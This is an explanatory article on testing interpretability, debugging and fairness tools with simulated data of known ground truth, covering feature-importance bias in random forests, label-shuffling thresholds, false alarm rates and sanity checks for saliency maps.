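# Testing interpretability, debugging and fairness tools on simulated data with a known answer

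## What does a test with simulated data check?

Machine-learning models learn to make predictions from examples. A bank, for instance, fits a model to past loans, each with some inputs (income, debts, repayment record) and a label (repaid or defaulted), then applies it to new applicants. The most accurate models, such as neural networks and large collections of decision trees, combine their inputs in so many ways that nobody can tell from the model why one applicant scored higher than another. Several kinds of software are meant to help. Explanation tools rate the inputs by their influence on a prediction, debugging tools search for mistakes in the data or the model, and fairness tools compare how a model treats different groups of people.

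This software can itself be wrong, and its mistakes are hard to notice on real data. MIT News gives the example of a network that seems to detect cancer in mammograms well, but may be relying on a watermark or timestamp that happens to accompany the tumours. If a doctor runs an explanation tool on that network and the tool highlights the tumour, the doctor cannot tell whether the network used the tumour or the tool drew a misleading picture. With simulated data, the tester knows beforehand what there is to find, having made up the data, and can check whether the tool finds it.

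### The tools

Most explanation tools produce a feature attribution, which is a score for how much each input contributed to a prediction. Local feature importance concerns a single prediction, such as the prediction for one applicant, while global feature importance describes the model over a whole dataset. Ways to measure global importance include shuffling the values in one column to see how much accuracy the model loses, and averaging the size of the local scores over many rows.

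Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. SHAP, a widely used program, applies them to models by treating the inputs as the players. Write *f*(*S*) for the model's output when only the inputs in the set *S* are available. The score of input *j*, out of *p* inputs in all, is then

$$\phi_j=\sum_{S\not\ni j}\frac{|S|!\,(p-|S|-1)!}{p!}\,\bigl[f(S\cup\{j\})-f(S)\bigr]$$

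The Shapley value of input *j* is the average change that *j* makes to the output, taken over every order in which the inputs could be added. Suppose a model predicts a 30% risk of default for the average applicant, 50% when given only this applicant's income, 40% when given only their debts, and 80% when given both. Income adds 20 points when it comes first and 40 when it comes second, so its Shapley value is 30 points. The same calculation gives debts a value of 20 points. The two values add up to the 50-point difference between this applicant's predicted risk and the average applicant's.

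LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) makes many altered copies of the case being explained, runs the model on them, and fits a simple linear formula to approximate the outputs, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original. The formula's coefficients are the explanation. A gradient saliency map, common for image networks, takes the derivative of the model's output with respect to each pixel and shows the results as a heatmap. The brightest pixels are those where a tiny change would change the output most.

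### From human judgement to simulated data

Different tools often give conflicting scores for the same model. In *XAI-Units*, a set of test cases for attribution tools, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) write that this "disagreement problem" defeats the tools' purpose, which is to make a model's reasoning clearer. The obvious way to choose between two explanations is to judge which makes more sense.

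Whether an explanation looks right to people is a poor guide to whether it is correct. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a review of 362 publications on evaluating explanations, reports that people trust a prediction more readily when it comes with an explanation, often without examining the explanation. Ratings of the same explanation also vary with the task and the rater's cultural background. An explanation can also be plausible to a person without being faithful to the model. If the mammogram network relies on the watermark, a correct heatmap will highlight the watermark and look broken, and people will find a wrong heatmap centred on the tumour more plausible. The review still treats human studies as the gold standard for finding out whether explanations help people, which is a separate question from whether they are true.

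Statisticians face a similar difficulty. They cannot check a new method for estimating a drug's effect against real trials alone, because nobody knows the drug's true effect. So they routinely simulate trials with an effect they choose and see how close the method's estimate comes to it. *Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods* (Morris, White and Crowther, 2017) found at least one simulation study in 199 of the 264 research articles in the 2015 volume of the journal *Statistics in Medicine*.

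In 2018 Patrick Hall and Navdeep Gill, of the software company H2O.ai, proposed testing explanation software in much the same way. Their book *An Introduction to Machine Learning Interpretability* suggested two checks. The first is to train a model on random data and check that the tool finds nothing much. The second is to train a model on data from a known formula and check that the explanations match the formula. Hall and Gill thought human studies were impractical for most companies, and cited research suggesting that people tend to favour simple explanations even when these are inaccurate. Later that year they and Lingyao Meng ran both checks in O'Reilly's *Testing machine learning explanation techniques*. The book's second edition (O'Reilly, 2019) added tests with planted errors and bias, because Hall and Gill knew of no formal methods for testing debugging or fairness tools.

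Hall, Gill and Meng's main reason for testing was what the statistician Leo Breiman called the multiplicity of good models. A complex algorithm can produce many models from the same data that are about equally accurate but work differently inside. One credit model may rely mainly on income and another on the interest rate, and correct explanations of the two will then differ. Conflicting explanations therefore don't show that a tool has failed, and an explanation can be stable but wrong. Hall, Gill and Meng add that models combine their inputs, whereas American lenders must typically give rejected applicants reasons that each refer to a single original input. Any such list of reasons is to some extent an approximation, so its accuracy has to be checked.

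### From formula to report

A complete test runs through a chain of steps:

generating function → data → trained model → tool → report

The generating function is the formula, written by the tester, that produces the labels from the inputs. Hall, Gill and Schmidt (2019), in *Proposed Guidelines for the Responsible Use of Explainable Machine Learning*, used one that sets the label to 1 when

$$num_1\cdot num_4+|num_8|\cdot num_9^2\ \ge\ 0.42$$

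and to 0 otherwise, where the *num*s are columns of numbers. They then switched roughly 15% of the labels, to make the task less clean. A tester who only compares the tool's report with this formula is checking every step in between at once, and each can go wrong.

Errors can enter before there is any model. Morris and colleagues mention a command in the statistics package Stata that expects a standard deviation where textbook notation gives a variance, which has misled several good programmers. The mistake goes unnoticed when the variance is 1, because the standard deviation is then also 1. Even when the code is correct, some irrelevant column in a small sample will correlate with the labels by chance. The formula also does not always give the full answer. The one above shows which four inputs matter, but not how much *num4* matters compared with *num9*. Statisticians have the same problem,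 and Morris describes the usual workaround in *Learning the truth in simulation studies*. They estimate the true value from a very large simulated dataset, so the answer key contains some error too.

The next step is to train the model, which may miss part of the formula or learn something that is not in it. In the 2018 formula test, for example, the model gave weight to a noise column.

The tool can also introduce error, partly because it approximates the model. When Hall (2018), in *On the Art and Science of Explainable Machine Learning*, applied LIME to three simulated cases, LIME's linear formulas accounted for only 40% to 72% of the variation in the model's predictions nearby. The tool's software can also have faults. Lee and colleagues found an implementation discrepancy in a popular attribution library while running their test cases.

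Finally, the result of a test depends on how someone reads the tool's output. LIME's scores are offsets from a local baseline, so if that baseline is high, every important input can get a negative score even when nothing is wrong. A reader who does not know this may wrongly record a failure.

When the report and the formula disagree, the tester still has to work out whether the explanation or the model is at fault. This difficulty takes its name from Akhavan Rahnama's (2023) *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It*. Hall, Gill and Meng addressed it by running several tools on the same model. If only one of them flags a noise column, they suspect the tool, and if all of them do, they suspect the model. This is sensible but not conclusive, because tools can share a weakness. For example, the general-purpose version of SHAP uses a variant of LIME, so agreement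 between those two is weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated methods.

### Truth about the data and truth about the model

The blame problem arises because this kind of test has two different right answers. For example, a made-up table might have three columns: yearly income, monthly income (yearly income divided by twelve) and shoe size. The tester sets the label to "repaid" whenever yearly income exceeds 40,000. One right answer is the truth about the data, which is the set of inputs that carry information about the label under the generating function. Here, only the two income columns do.

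Now suppose the trained model ignores yearly income, relies on monthly income, and gives a little weight to shoe size because of a fluke in the sample. The truth about the model is which inputs or internal parts it uses, here monthly income and shoe size. A tool that reports exactly those two is right about the model but makes two mistakes when scored against the formula.

Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti draw this distinction in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) and choose the truth about the model, but researchers disagree about which of the two an explanation should match.

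Testers can try to design the data so that an accurate model has to rely on the planted feature. The software package *xaitimesynth* (2026) generates artificial time series in which one planted feature is the only difference between the classes, so a model that classifies them accurately very likely relies on it. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) applies the same reasoning to images, with circles, squares and triangles pasted onto crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* picture books. The scenes are unrelated to the class, so a heatmap that highlights them is probably wrong. This reasoning works only if the planted feature is the only clue to the class. In the loan table, perfect accuracy would not show which of the two income columns the model had used.

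Lee and colleagues set a stricter standard and also build the model by hand, choosing a small network's weights so that they know how it computes its output. They cite Breiman too, arguing that if many models fit the same data, one cannot tell from the data alone what a particular model is doing. On this view, the 2018 argument for testing explanations also limits what a test with an ordinary trained model can establish. A hand-built model is less realistic, but Lee and colleagues say they were not aiming for realism.

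### The tests

In pure noise data, no input is related to the label. A working explanation tool should not score any input much higher than the others, and its local scores should be small and fall on both sides of zero. A fairness tool should find no gap between groups larger than chance would produce.

A test with random labels starts from real inputs, often photographs, and shuffles the labels so that they no longer relate to the inputs. A large network can still memorise the label of each training image, but what it learns doesn't hold for new images. Explanations of its predictions should look clearly different from those for a network trained on the correct labels. If they hardly change, they probably depend more on the image than on what the network learned.

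A test with simulated data checks whether an explanation tool gives high scores to the inputs in the known generating formula and low scores to the rest. If the tool plots relationships, the test also checks whether it recovers their shape, such as the curve that a squared term produces.

In the remaining tests, the tester deliberately introduces a fault. To test with switched labels, the tester changes a known fraction of correct labels to the wrong class, for example by recording 5% of repaid loans as defaults. A debugging tool should rank those rows among the most likely errors. Injected noise is random error added to the generating function's output or to a model's predictions. If the tester adds it to selected predictions, a debugging tool should identify the affected rows. If the tester spreads it evenly over the labels, there are no special rows to find, but an explanation tool should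 still rank the real inputs above the irrelevant ones as long as the model can learn the formula.

The tester plants bias by making the label depend on group membership, or on a stand-in for it such as a postcode. A fairness tool should then identify the right group and report a gap of roughly the right size. Hall and Gill also want these tools to catch bias that affects only some individuals, which is harder because an average over the whole group can hide it.

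### False alarms and detections

A single run of any of these tests is weak evidence, because a noise column can look important, or a planted error ordinary, by chance. Testers therefore repeat the experiment on many fresh datasets and measure two rates. The false alarm rate, which statisticians call the type I error rate, is how often a tool reports a finding when there is none. The detection rate, or power, is how often it reports a planted signal or error. Neither rate means much without the other, because a tool that flags every row of a table will flag every planted error in it, and every correct row too.

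Counting findings requires a rule for what qualifies as one, and attribution scores do not come with such a rule. An importance of 0.07 may be large for one model and trivial for another. A tester can set a threshold using the null distribution, the spread of results a tool gives when there is nothing to find. For example, the tester could generate 1,000 datasets of pure noise, train a model on each, and record the highest score the tool gives to any input each time. About 5% of these highest scores will exceed the 950th value in ascending order, so a score above that value in a real analysis deserves attention. *XAItest*, a package in the Bioconductor software collection for biologists, automates a related procedure, using simulated data to set a new threshold for importance scores in each experiment.

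The rates are estimates too, and their precision depends on the number of repetitions. For a rate *r* measured over *n* independent runs, the standard error is √(*r*(1−*r*)/*n*). A false alarm rate of 5% has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points after 100 runs and 0.7 after 1,000. Morris and colleagues complain that few simulation studies in medical statistics acknowledge this uncertainty. A thousand runs take little computing time for small tables, but for a large image network they could mean training a thousand networks.

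## What should a tool report when there is nothing to find?

For their first check in 2018, Hall, Gill and Meng trained a gradient-boosted model on pure noise. Such a model adds up many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of the earlier ones. They built the model with XGBoost and measured global importance with XGBoost's own score, SHAP and treeinterpreter. Treeinterpreter follows a row down each tree and credits every change in the predicted value to the input the tree split on at that point. None of the three measures gave any input much more weight than the rest.

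The O'Reilly article tests local importance by running LIME, treeinterpreter and SHAP on the row with the median prediction. The contributions were small, some positive and some negative, with no clear pattern. The article treats this as a good sign for both the model and the tools, because XGBoost had not overfitted the noise and the tools matched one another and the known answer.

That reasoning is fair, since a flat chart is unlikely unless the model has learned little and the tool adds little of its own. But the evidence comes from one dataset, one model and, for the local scores, one row. Loecher (2020), in *From unbiased MDI Feature Importance to Explainable AI for Trees*, notes that SHAP's method for tree models is based on the same idea as treeinterpreter, so their agreement is weaker evidence. Whether a noise test reveals a fault also depends on the kind of noise the tester adds.

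### Columns with many categories

Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues had already run a noise test with a worse result in *Bias in random forest variable importance measures* (2007). They studied random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. Each tree trains on a bootstrap sample of rows drawn at random with replacement, so some rows appear more than once and about 37% do not appear at all.

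The importance score was Gini importance, also called mean decrease in impurity (MDI). A tree splits its rows into two groups so that the labels within each group are as little mixed as possible. If a share *p* of the labels in a group are "yes", the group's Gini impurity is proportional to *p*(1−*p*), which is highest when the labels are evenly divided and zero when they all agree. An input's Gini importance is the total fall in impurity from all the splits made on that input.

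Strobl and colleagues generated 1,000 datasets, each with 120 rows and five inputs. One input was a continuous number, and the others were categories with 2, 4, 10 and 20 possible values. The label was a coin flip, independent of the inputs, so a sound importance score should have averaged about the same for all five. Gini importance instead strongly favoured the continuous input and those with many categories.

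The cause is the number of splits a tree can try. A column with *k* categories can be divided into two groups in 2^(*k*−1) − 1 ways, which is 1 for two categories, 511 for ten and 524,287 for twenty. The tree keeps the best split it finds, and the best of half a million useless splits will usually look better than the only split on a yes/no column. With about six rows per category, some of the twenty categories will be mostly "yes" by luck, and the tree can group those together.

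Strobl and colleagues found a second, weaker cause in the bootstrap. When they tested each noise column for association with the label, the p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they should. When they repeated the test on a bootstrap sample of the same rows, the p-values shifted towards zero. Leaving out some rows and repeating others exaggerates any chance pattern in the original sample, especially where each category has few rows. A larger sample does not help, because the bootstrap sample grows with it.

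Their remedy was a different forest program, cforest, which chooses the input for each split using a statistical test that accounts for the number of categories. It removed the bias only when the trees were also trained on rows drawn without replacement. It was also slower, taking 4.8 seconds on a dataset of 876 rows, compared with 0.2 seconds for the standard program.

This matters for the 2018 result because SHAP has the same weakness. Loecher repeated the coin-flip design and found that SHAP gave higher importance to the continuous input and to inputs with many categories. If a tester fills the noise table with columns of a single type, the chart comes out flat despite this bias.

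### Training rows and held-out rows

Gini importance goes wrong partly because it scores a split on the same rows that the tree used to choose it. We can calculate how much this matters for the 20-category column, assuming each category has exactly six rows and the labels are fair coin flips. Suppose a model predicts for each category the share of "yes" labels among its six rows. A model that ignored the column would predict the overall share for every row.

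| Average squared error | Training rows | New rows |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring the column | 0.248 | 0.252 |
| Using the 20 categories | 0.208 | 0.292 |

Each category average is computed from only six labels and fits them too closely, so the error on the training rows falls from 0.25 × (1 − 1/120) to 0.25 × (1 − 1/6). On new rows the averages are wrong by chance, and the error rises from 0.25 × (1 + 1/120) to 0.25 × (1 + 1/6). Using an uninformative column therefore lowers the training error by 16% and raises the error on new rows by about 16%. For a two-category column, both changes are below 1%.

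Random forests resist overfitting in their predictions because they average many trees, but *Unbiased variable importance for random forests* (2020) points out that their default importance score lacks this protection. In its example, a forest predicts who survived the sinking of the *Titanic* from inputs that include the passenger's ID number. The ID has no bearing on survival, yet it ranks third in Gini importance. In *A Debiased MDI Feature Importance Measure for Random Forests*, Li and Wang (2019) proved a bound on the importance given to noise inputs and found that the bias is worse in deep trees, whose last splits rest on very few rows.

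Each tree in a random forest is trained on a bootstrap sample. The rows missing from that sample, called out-of-bag rows, provide held-out data without a separate split. Permutation importance uses these rows to measure how much accuracy falls when one column is shuffled. In Loecher's analysis of the *Titanic* data, passenger ID had almost no permutation importance, while treeinterpreter and SHAP both assigned it a sizeable share of the importance.

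Computing SHAP only on out-of-bag rows did not fix the problem, because global SHAP importance ignores the sign of the local scores. A forest that has split on passenger ID also changes its predictions with the ID on new rows, and the average size of those changes is well above zero. Loecher's correction multiplies each SHAP value by the row's actual label before averaging. Changes unrelated to survival then cancel out, and the ID's score disappears. One could argue that the uncorrected score described the model correctly, since the forest did use the ID, and was misleading only about the data.

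Other repairs adjust Gini importance. Li and Wang recompute it with out-of-bag rows, and Nembrini, König and Wright (2018), in *The revival of the Gini importance?*, offer a correction that is almost as fast to compute as the original score. For SHAP, Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models*, replace each value with a range, which they calculate by adding a few hypothetical rows of unknown class to the trees. They then use the ranges to discount uninformative inputs.

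### A threshold from shuffled labels

Using held-out rows does not remove every difference between noise columns. In Strobl and colleagues' noise data, permutation importance averaged close to zero for all five inputs, but it varied much more across datasets for the 20-category column than for the yes/no column. An analyst has only one dataset, in which the 20-category column may score high by luck, so no single cut-off suits both columns.

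Altmann and colleagues (2010), in *Permutation importance*, gave each input its own cut-off. Despite the title, their method shuffles the labels, whereas ordinary permutation importance shuffles an input. It works with Gini importance or any other score:

1. Train the model on the real data and record the importance of every input.
2. Shuffle the label column and leave the inputs as they are.
3. Train a new model on the shuffled data and record the importances again.
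4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, say *S* times. The *S* scores for each input form its null distribution.
5. For each input, count how many of its null scores equal or exceed its real score. If the count is *c*, the p-value is (*c* + 1)/(*S* + 1).

Shuffling the labels removes any real link between them and the inputs but keeps the rest of the table intact, including the number of categories in each column and the correlations between columns. Suppose a 20-category column has a real score of 0.30 and a yes/no column has 0.12. If shuffled labels give the first column scores between 0.25 and 0.38 and the second between 0.02 and 0.06, then only the yes/no column scores higher than it did with shuffled labels, although its real score is less than half as large as the other column's. In simulations by Altmann and colleagues, the method recovered the informative inputs and did not give significant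 p-values to uninformative ones. *Exploratory integration of near-infrared spectroscopy with clinical data*, a 2025 study on detecting hepatitis C in blood serum, applied a modified version of the method to Gini importance.

Because training hundreds of extra models is slow, Altmann and colleagues also fitted a standard curve, such as a normal or gamma distribution, to a smaller number of null scores and read the p-value from the curve. This saves time but requires the curve to have the right shape far out in the tail, where there are few null scores to check it against.

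The p-value also has a limited meaning. *Evaluation of variable selection methods for random forests and omics data sets* explains that shuffling the labels simulates the "complete null hypothesis", under which no input is related to the outcome. Real data seldom fit this hypothesis, and when one column matters, another that is merely correlated with it can also score above its null distribution. *Conditional variable importance for random forests* (Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues, 2008) addresses this problem by shuffling an input only among rows that have similar values for the related inputs.

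### Counting false alarms

Even if the p-value for each input is correct, the probability of a false alarm grows with the number of inputs tested. If a tester checks 20 independent noise inputs at the 5% level, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The same arithmetic applies to a fairness tool that compares 20 groups, or to a search through the thousands of internal parts of a language model.

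The simplest fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 20 inputs, each is tested at 0.25%, which lowers the chance of any false alarm to just under 5%. But the p-value in step 5 cannot be smaller than 1/(*S* + 1), so stricter levels need more shuffles. Müller, Hornung and colleagues (2026) calculate in *ShadowVIMP* that a table of 5,000 inputs would take about 100,000 rounds. Their method avoids needing so many by putting the null scores of all inputs on a common scale and pooling them.

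A tool that raises no false alarms in *n* independent runs may also still have a high false alarm rate if *n* is small. The usual standard error is zero in this case, which understates the uncertainty. A better approach is to find the highest true rate *r* that would still give a 1-in-20 chance of no false alarms. Solving (1 − *r*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives roughly *r* = 3/*n* when *n* is large. A hundred clean runs are compatible with a false alarm rate of up to about 3%, ten with up to 26%, and one, such as the global test of 2018, with up to 95%.

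Müller and colleagues measured false alarm rates for three methods for identifying which inputs matter in a random forest. They generated 100 datasets of 100 rows with twelve noise inputs, four of which were strongly correlated. Boruta, a widely used method, adds a shuffled copy of every column and keeps the original columns that repeatedly score higher than the best copy. It flagged 17.2% of the noise inputs, and in 63 of the 100 datasets it flagged at least one. Rfvimptest, which shuffles and retests one column at a time, flagged 15.1%. The new method, shadowVIMP, flagged 5.6%, close to the intended 5%.

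Nearly all of the excess came from the four correlated columns. Boruta flagged each of them in 34% to 37% of the datasets, and each of the other eight in 5% to 11%. Müller and colleagues attribute this to a tendency for correlated noise columns to get slightly inflated scores. Shuffling the columns one by one breaks the correlation, so the shuffled copies lack the inflation and the real columns beat them too often. ShadowVIMP keeps each row of inputs together when it shuffles, so its copies stay correlated.

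An earlier simulation study, *The behaviour of random forest permutation-based variable importance measures under predictor correlation*, found that raw permutation importance was unbiased on correlated noise and became biased only when scaled by its own variability. Rfvimptest used the raw form but still flagged the correlated columns 32% of the time. An unbiased average may not prevent false positives if the spread differs between columns, as it did with Strobl and colleagues' categories.

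### Signal and noise in the same data

A tool that never reports anything passes every noise test. Burns, Thomason and Tansey (2020) give an example in *Interpreting Black Box Models via Hypothesis Testing*. Their test replaces an input with random draws and checks whether the model's actual output stands out from the outputs those draws produce. They set it to keep the false discovery rate, the share of reported findings that are false, below 20%. For a neural network with independent inputs, the test found 98% of the important inputs, and 14% of its findings were false. For a hand-written formula with sudden jumps and correlated inputs, it reported nothing, so it made no false discoveries but missed every important input.

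For this reason, many designs put informative and useless inputs in the same table. In the second half of Strobl and colleagues' study, the label had a 30% chance of being "yes" for one value of the yes/no column and a 70% chance for the other. Gini importance still failed to identify that column. Permutation importance ranked it first in 93% of datasets with a standard forest and in 99% with cforest without replacement. When they weakened the link to 45% against 55%, the standard forest ranked the column first in only 19% of datasets, no better than picking one of the five columns at random. Cforest did so in 37%.

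Loecher tried a larger mixture of 50 inputs, each with one more possible value than the last. Five of the first ten influenced the label, and the rest were noise. He measured each score by its AUC, here the probability that a randomly chosen influential input ranks above a randomly chosen noise input (guessing gives 0.5). SHAP reached 0.66 and permutation importance 0.65, while the best of the corrected Gini scores reached 0.92. Ordinary Gini importance got 0.10, far worse than guessing, because the influential inputs were all among those with few possible values.

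Mixed data can also show that a method is both too strict and too lax. On a version of Strobl and colleagues' design with one real input, Boruta detected that input in only 47% of datasets, while shadowVIMP detected it in 96%. Müller and colleagues attribute this to Boruta's threshold, which is the highest score among all the shuffled copies and tends to come from the copy of the 20-category column. In another design, with 30 real inputs among 5,000, Boruta flagged only about 0.1% of the noise inputs, but there were so many of them that 95 of 100 datasets had at least one false alarm.

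The same design can test a whole analysis pipeline. Nagarajan and Venkatapathy (*MIRROR*, 2026) built a prototype that classifies chest X-rays, marks the relevant region and drafts a report. To check their training and scoring code, they generated 1,400 artificial images with 14 possible labels. They chose seven labels in advance and planted a visible blob for each. The other seven had no visible sign in the images. On 350 held-out images, the classifier's mean AUROC (the AUC for separating images with a label from those without it) was 0.917 for the planted labels and 0.533 for the others. The lowest score for a planted label was 0.866, and the highest for an unplanted label was 0.620.

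Because the two groups did not overlap, and the blank labels fell on both sides of 0.5, Nagarajan and Venkatapathy concluded that their scores reflected real signal and that no label information was leaking into the test. The check covers the classifier and the scoring code, but not the heatmaps that mark the relevant region, which they had not tested for faithfulness. The seven blank labels also serve as a small null distribution. One of them, hernia, scored 0.620 by chance alone, so a score of about 0.6 on a test set of this size is little evidence that the classifier has learned anything.

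## Do explanations change when a network is trained on random labels?

Altmann and colleagues shuffled labels to find out how high an importance score can rise by chance. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) used the same method to test whether heatmaps meant to explain image networks depend on what the networks have learned. In their example, someone assigns diagnoses to CT scans at random and trains a new network on them. If this produces the same heatmaps as training on the real diagnoses, the heatmaps cannot have explained how a scan relates to its diagnosis.

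Their data randomization test has five steps:

1. Train a network on correctly labelled images.
2. Shuffle the labels across the training set and train a second network of the same design until it gets more than 95% of the shuffled labels right.
3. Confirm that the second network does no better than guessing on new images.
4. Run the explanation method on both networks, using the same test images.
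5. Measure how similar the two heatmaps of each image are.

The 95% threshold ensures that the second network has memorised its images. If training stopped earlier, the network might have learned almost nothing, and a change in the heatmaps would only show that trained and untrained networks differ. Adebayo and colleagues ran the test on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes), with a convolutional network and a simpler, fully connected one.

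Their companion test randomizes the network's weights, the numbers it learns in training. It requires no retraining, so it is practical for large networks too. An image passes through the network's layers in order, starting with the bottom layers, which respond to simple patterns such as edges, and ending with the top layer, which outputs a score for each class. In the cascading version of the test, the tester replaces the top layer's weights with random numbers and recomputes the heatmap, then does the same for each next layer down until no learned weights remain. This took 17 stages for Inception v3, a network that classifies ImageNet photographs. In the independent version, the tester randomizes one layer at a time and keeps the learned weights in all the others.

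### Comparing two heatmaps

Adebayo and colleagues used four measures of similarity. Two are versions of Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of the pixels in two maps when they are ranked by score. It is 1 if the orders match, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. A positive score means that a pixel counts towards the class, and a negative score means that it counts against it. One version ranks the signed scores and the other ranks their absolute values. If four pixels score 5, −4, 2 and −1 in one map and −5, 4, −2 and 1 in the other, the first version gives −1 and the second gives 1.

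The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the maps through a small sliding window, here five pixels wide. For two patches *A* and *B*, it is

$$\frac{2m_Am_B+k_1}{m_A^2+m_B^2+k_1}\cdot\frac{2c_{AB}+k_2}{v_A+v_B+k_2}$$

where *m* is a patch's average score, *v* is its variance, *c*<sub>*AB*</sub> is the covariance of the two patches, and *k*₁ and *k*₂ are constants. The fourth measure, the histogram of gradients (HOG), divides each map into cells of 16 by 16 pixels, records the directions in which the brightness changes within each cell, and correlates the two sets of records. It therefore responds mainly to outlines.

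To calibrate the measures, Adebayo and colleagues compared heatmaps for 50 ImageNet images against random noise. All four measures were within 0.005 of zero, so a clearly higher score means two maps have something in common. The calibration did not include pairs of networks trained on the same correct labels from different random starts. The heatmaps from such a pair would also differ somewhat, so without that baseline it is hard to say how much of a change comes from the shuffled labels.

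### Which methods passed

Several of the methods in the table below depend on ReLUs, units that pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero.

| Method | How it scores the pixels | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Derivative of the class score with respect to each pixel | Passed |
| SmoothGrad | Average of the gradient maps for many noisy copies of the image | Changed substantially with random labels |
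| GradCAM | Weighted sum of the last convolutional layer's outputs, with weights taken from the gradient | Passed |
| Guided Backpropagation | Gradient, with negative values set to zero at every ReLU on the way back to the pixels | Failed |
| Guided GradCAM | GradCAM map multiplied by the Guided Backpropagation map | Failed |
| Gradient × input | Gradient multiplied by the pixel's own value | Signs changed, but the image stayed visible |
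| Integrated gradients | Average gradient between a blank image and the real one, multiplied by the difference between them | Signs changed, but the image stayed visible |

In the weight test, the maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM stayed the same for every network and dataset, no matter how many layers Adebayo and colleagues randomized. They also tried Guided Backpropagation on a network that estimates children's ages from bone X-rays. After they replaced all the network's weights with random numbers, the heatmap looked almost the same as the original.

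Guided Backpropagation failed less completely with random labels. Its maps changed visibly, but for a network trained on digits with shuffled labels, it still gave positive scores to most of the digit. A person looking at such a map could easily take it for a sensible explanation.

Adebayo and colleagues also compared the heatmaps with the output of an edge detector, a standard program that marks sharp transitions in an image. The edge detector uses no network and no training, but its output looked very similar to some of the heatmaps, especially those from the two methods that failed. A viewer who sees the outline of a bird in a heatmap may conclude that the network has recognised the bird, even though an edge detector would produce a similar outline from any photograph of a bird.

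A simple network shows how this can happen. Suppose it slides one 3 × 3 filter over the image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results. The gradient at a pixel then depends only on the filter and on which of the nine nearby ReLUs are active. Inside a uniform area all nine are in the same state, so every pixel gets the same score. At an edge some are active and others are not, so the scores differ and the edge shows up, even if the filter's weights are random. Adebayo and colleagues suggest that something similar may happen in deeper networks.

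"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" concluded that the methods that failed its tests are unsuitable for debugging a model. Adebayo later tested that use directly with planted faults. But the paper presented its tests as a step towards more rigorous evaluation, "rather than a verdict on existing methods".

### Why integrated gradients looked unchanged

In the weight test on Inception v3, the bird in the photograph was still recognisable in the integrated-gradients map after several stages of randomization. SSIM, HOG and the rank correlation with absolute values also stayed high. Without absolute values, the rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. The formula explains the discrepancy. For an image *x*, a baseline image *x*′ (usually black) and a network *F*, the score of pixel *i* is

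$$(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In integrated gradients, the network affects only the integral. When the baseline is black, the factor in front of the integral is the image itself. If the weights are random, the integral is roughly noise, so the map is the image multiplied by noise. The signs are then arbitrary, but bright pixels still tend to get large scores and black pixels always get zero. Adebayo and colleagues confirmed this by multiplying images by random numbers, which left the images' structure visible.

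An earlier workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), by four of the same researchers, had counted the high correlation as evidence against integrated gradients. Sundararajan and Taly (2018), in *A Note about*, that claim, replied that it came from dropping the signs and from counting pixels that score zero by construction. They had helped to invent the method. In a typical MNIST image, nearly 80% of the pixels are black. If a share *q* of the pixels scores zero in both maps and the absolute scores of the rest are unrelated, the rank correlation works out at

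$$\frac{3q}{3q+(1-q)^2}$$

which is 0.98 when *q* is 0.8. Two maps with nothing in common except the black background would therefore look almost identical by this measure. When Sundararajan and Taly kept the signs, the correlation fell to 0.0. When they dropped the signs but left out the black pixels, it levelled off at about 0.4. They got nearly the same value, 0.42, by multiplying the same image by two sets of random numbers.

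*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* appeared later that year and reported the correlation both with and without absolute values. This settled the numerical dispute, but people look at heatmaps, many of which show only absolute values. Sundararajan and Taly recommended showing positive and negative scores separately, and agreed that methods for displaying attributions needed more work.

In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) measured the effect of the image factor by removing it. They call maps with the factor global and maps without it local. On Inception, the local maps looked random from the third stage of the cascade onwards, and their SSIM with the original maps was about half that of the global maps. The result was similar in the random label test on MNIST, where the global maps kept the shape of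 the digit and the local maps had almost no visible structure. Kokhlikyan and colleagues advise users to compute and compare both versions.

### Different tasks, different verdicts

The same method can also pass on one kind of data and fail on another. Kokhlikyan and colleagues repeated the weight test on BERT, a language model they had trained to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. Both versions of integrated gradients passed, with a median similarity close to zero after randomization. BERT represents each word or word fragment as a long list of numbers, and a word's score is the sum of the scores of those numbers. Positive and negative scores largely cancel in the sum, so little of the input's own pattern remains.

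Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that Guided Backpropagation may have failed because of the images. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so even an untrained network can respond to it. The correct heatmap for a trained network also highlights the digit, so the two networks' heatmaps may agree even if the method works perfectly. The task is a confounder because it determines both what the trained network learns and which images the tester uses.

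They designed tasks in which the correct map should differ from an untrained network's map, and repeated the weight test:

- In the first task, they deleted the bottom half of half the digits, and the network had to recognise which images were incomplete. For an intact digit, the Guided Backpropagation map from this network clearly differed from the map for an untrained one.
- In the second, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit. One network learned to name the digit and another to name the addition, both with 99% accuracy. Each network's maps highlighted the object it had to name.
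- In the third, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. The trained network was right about 77% of the time. Its maps highlighted the relevant photograph, while those of an untrained network covered both.

Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed all three, so Yona and Greenfeld see no reason to prefer one over the other based on this test. They still accept that a useful explanation must depend on the model, but they worry that almost every method may pass once the tasks are chosen carefully, which would make the test too weak to be very useful.

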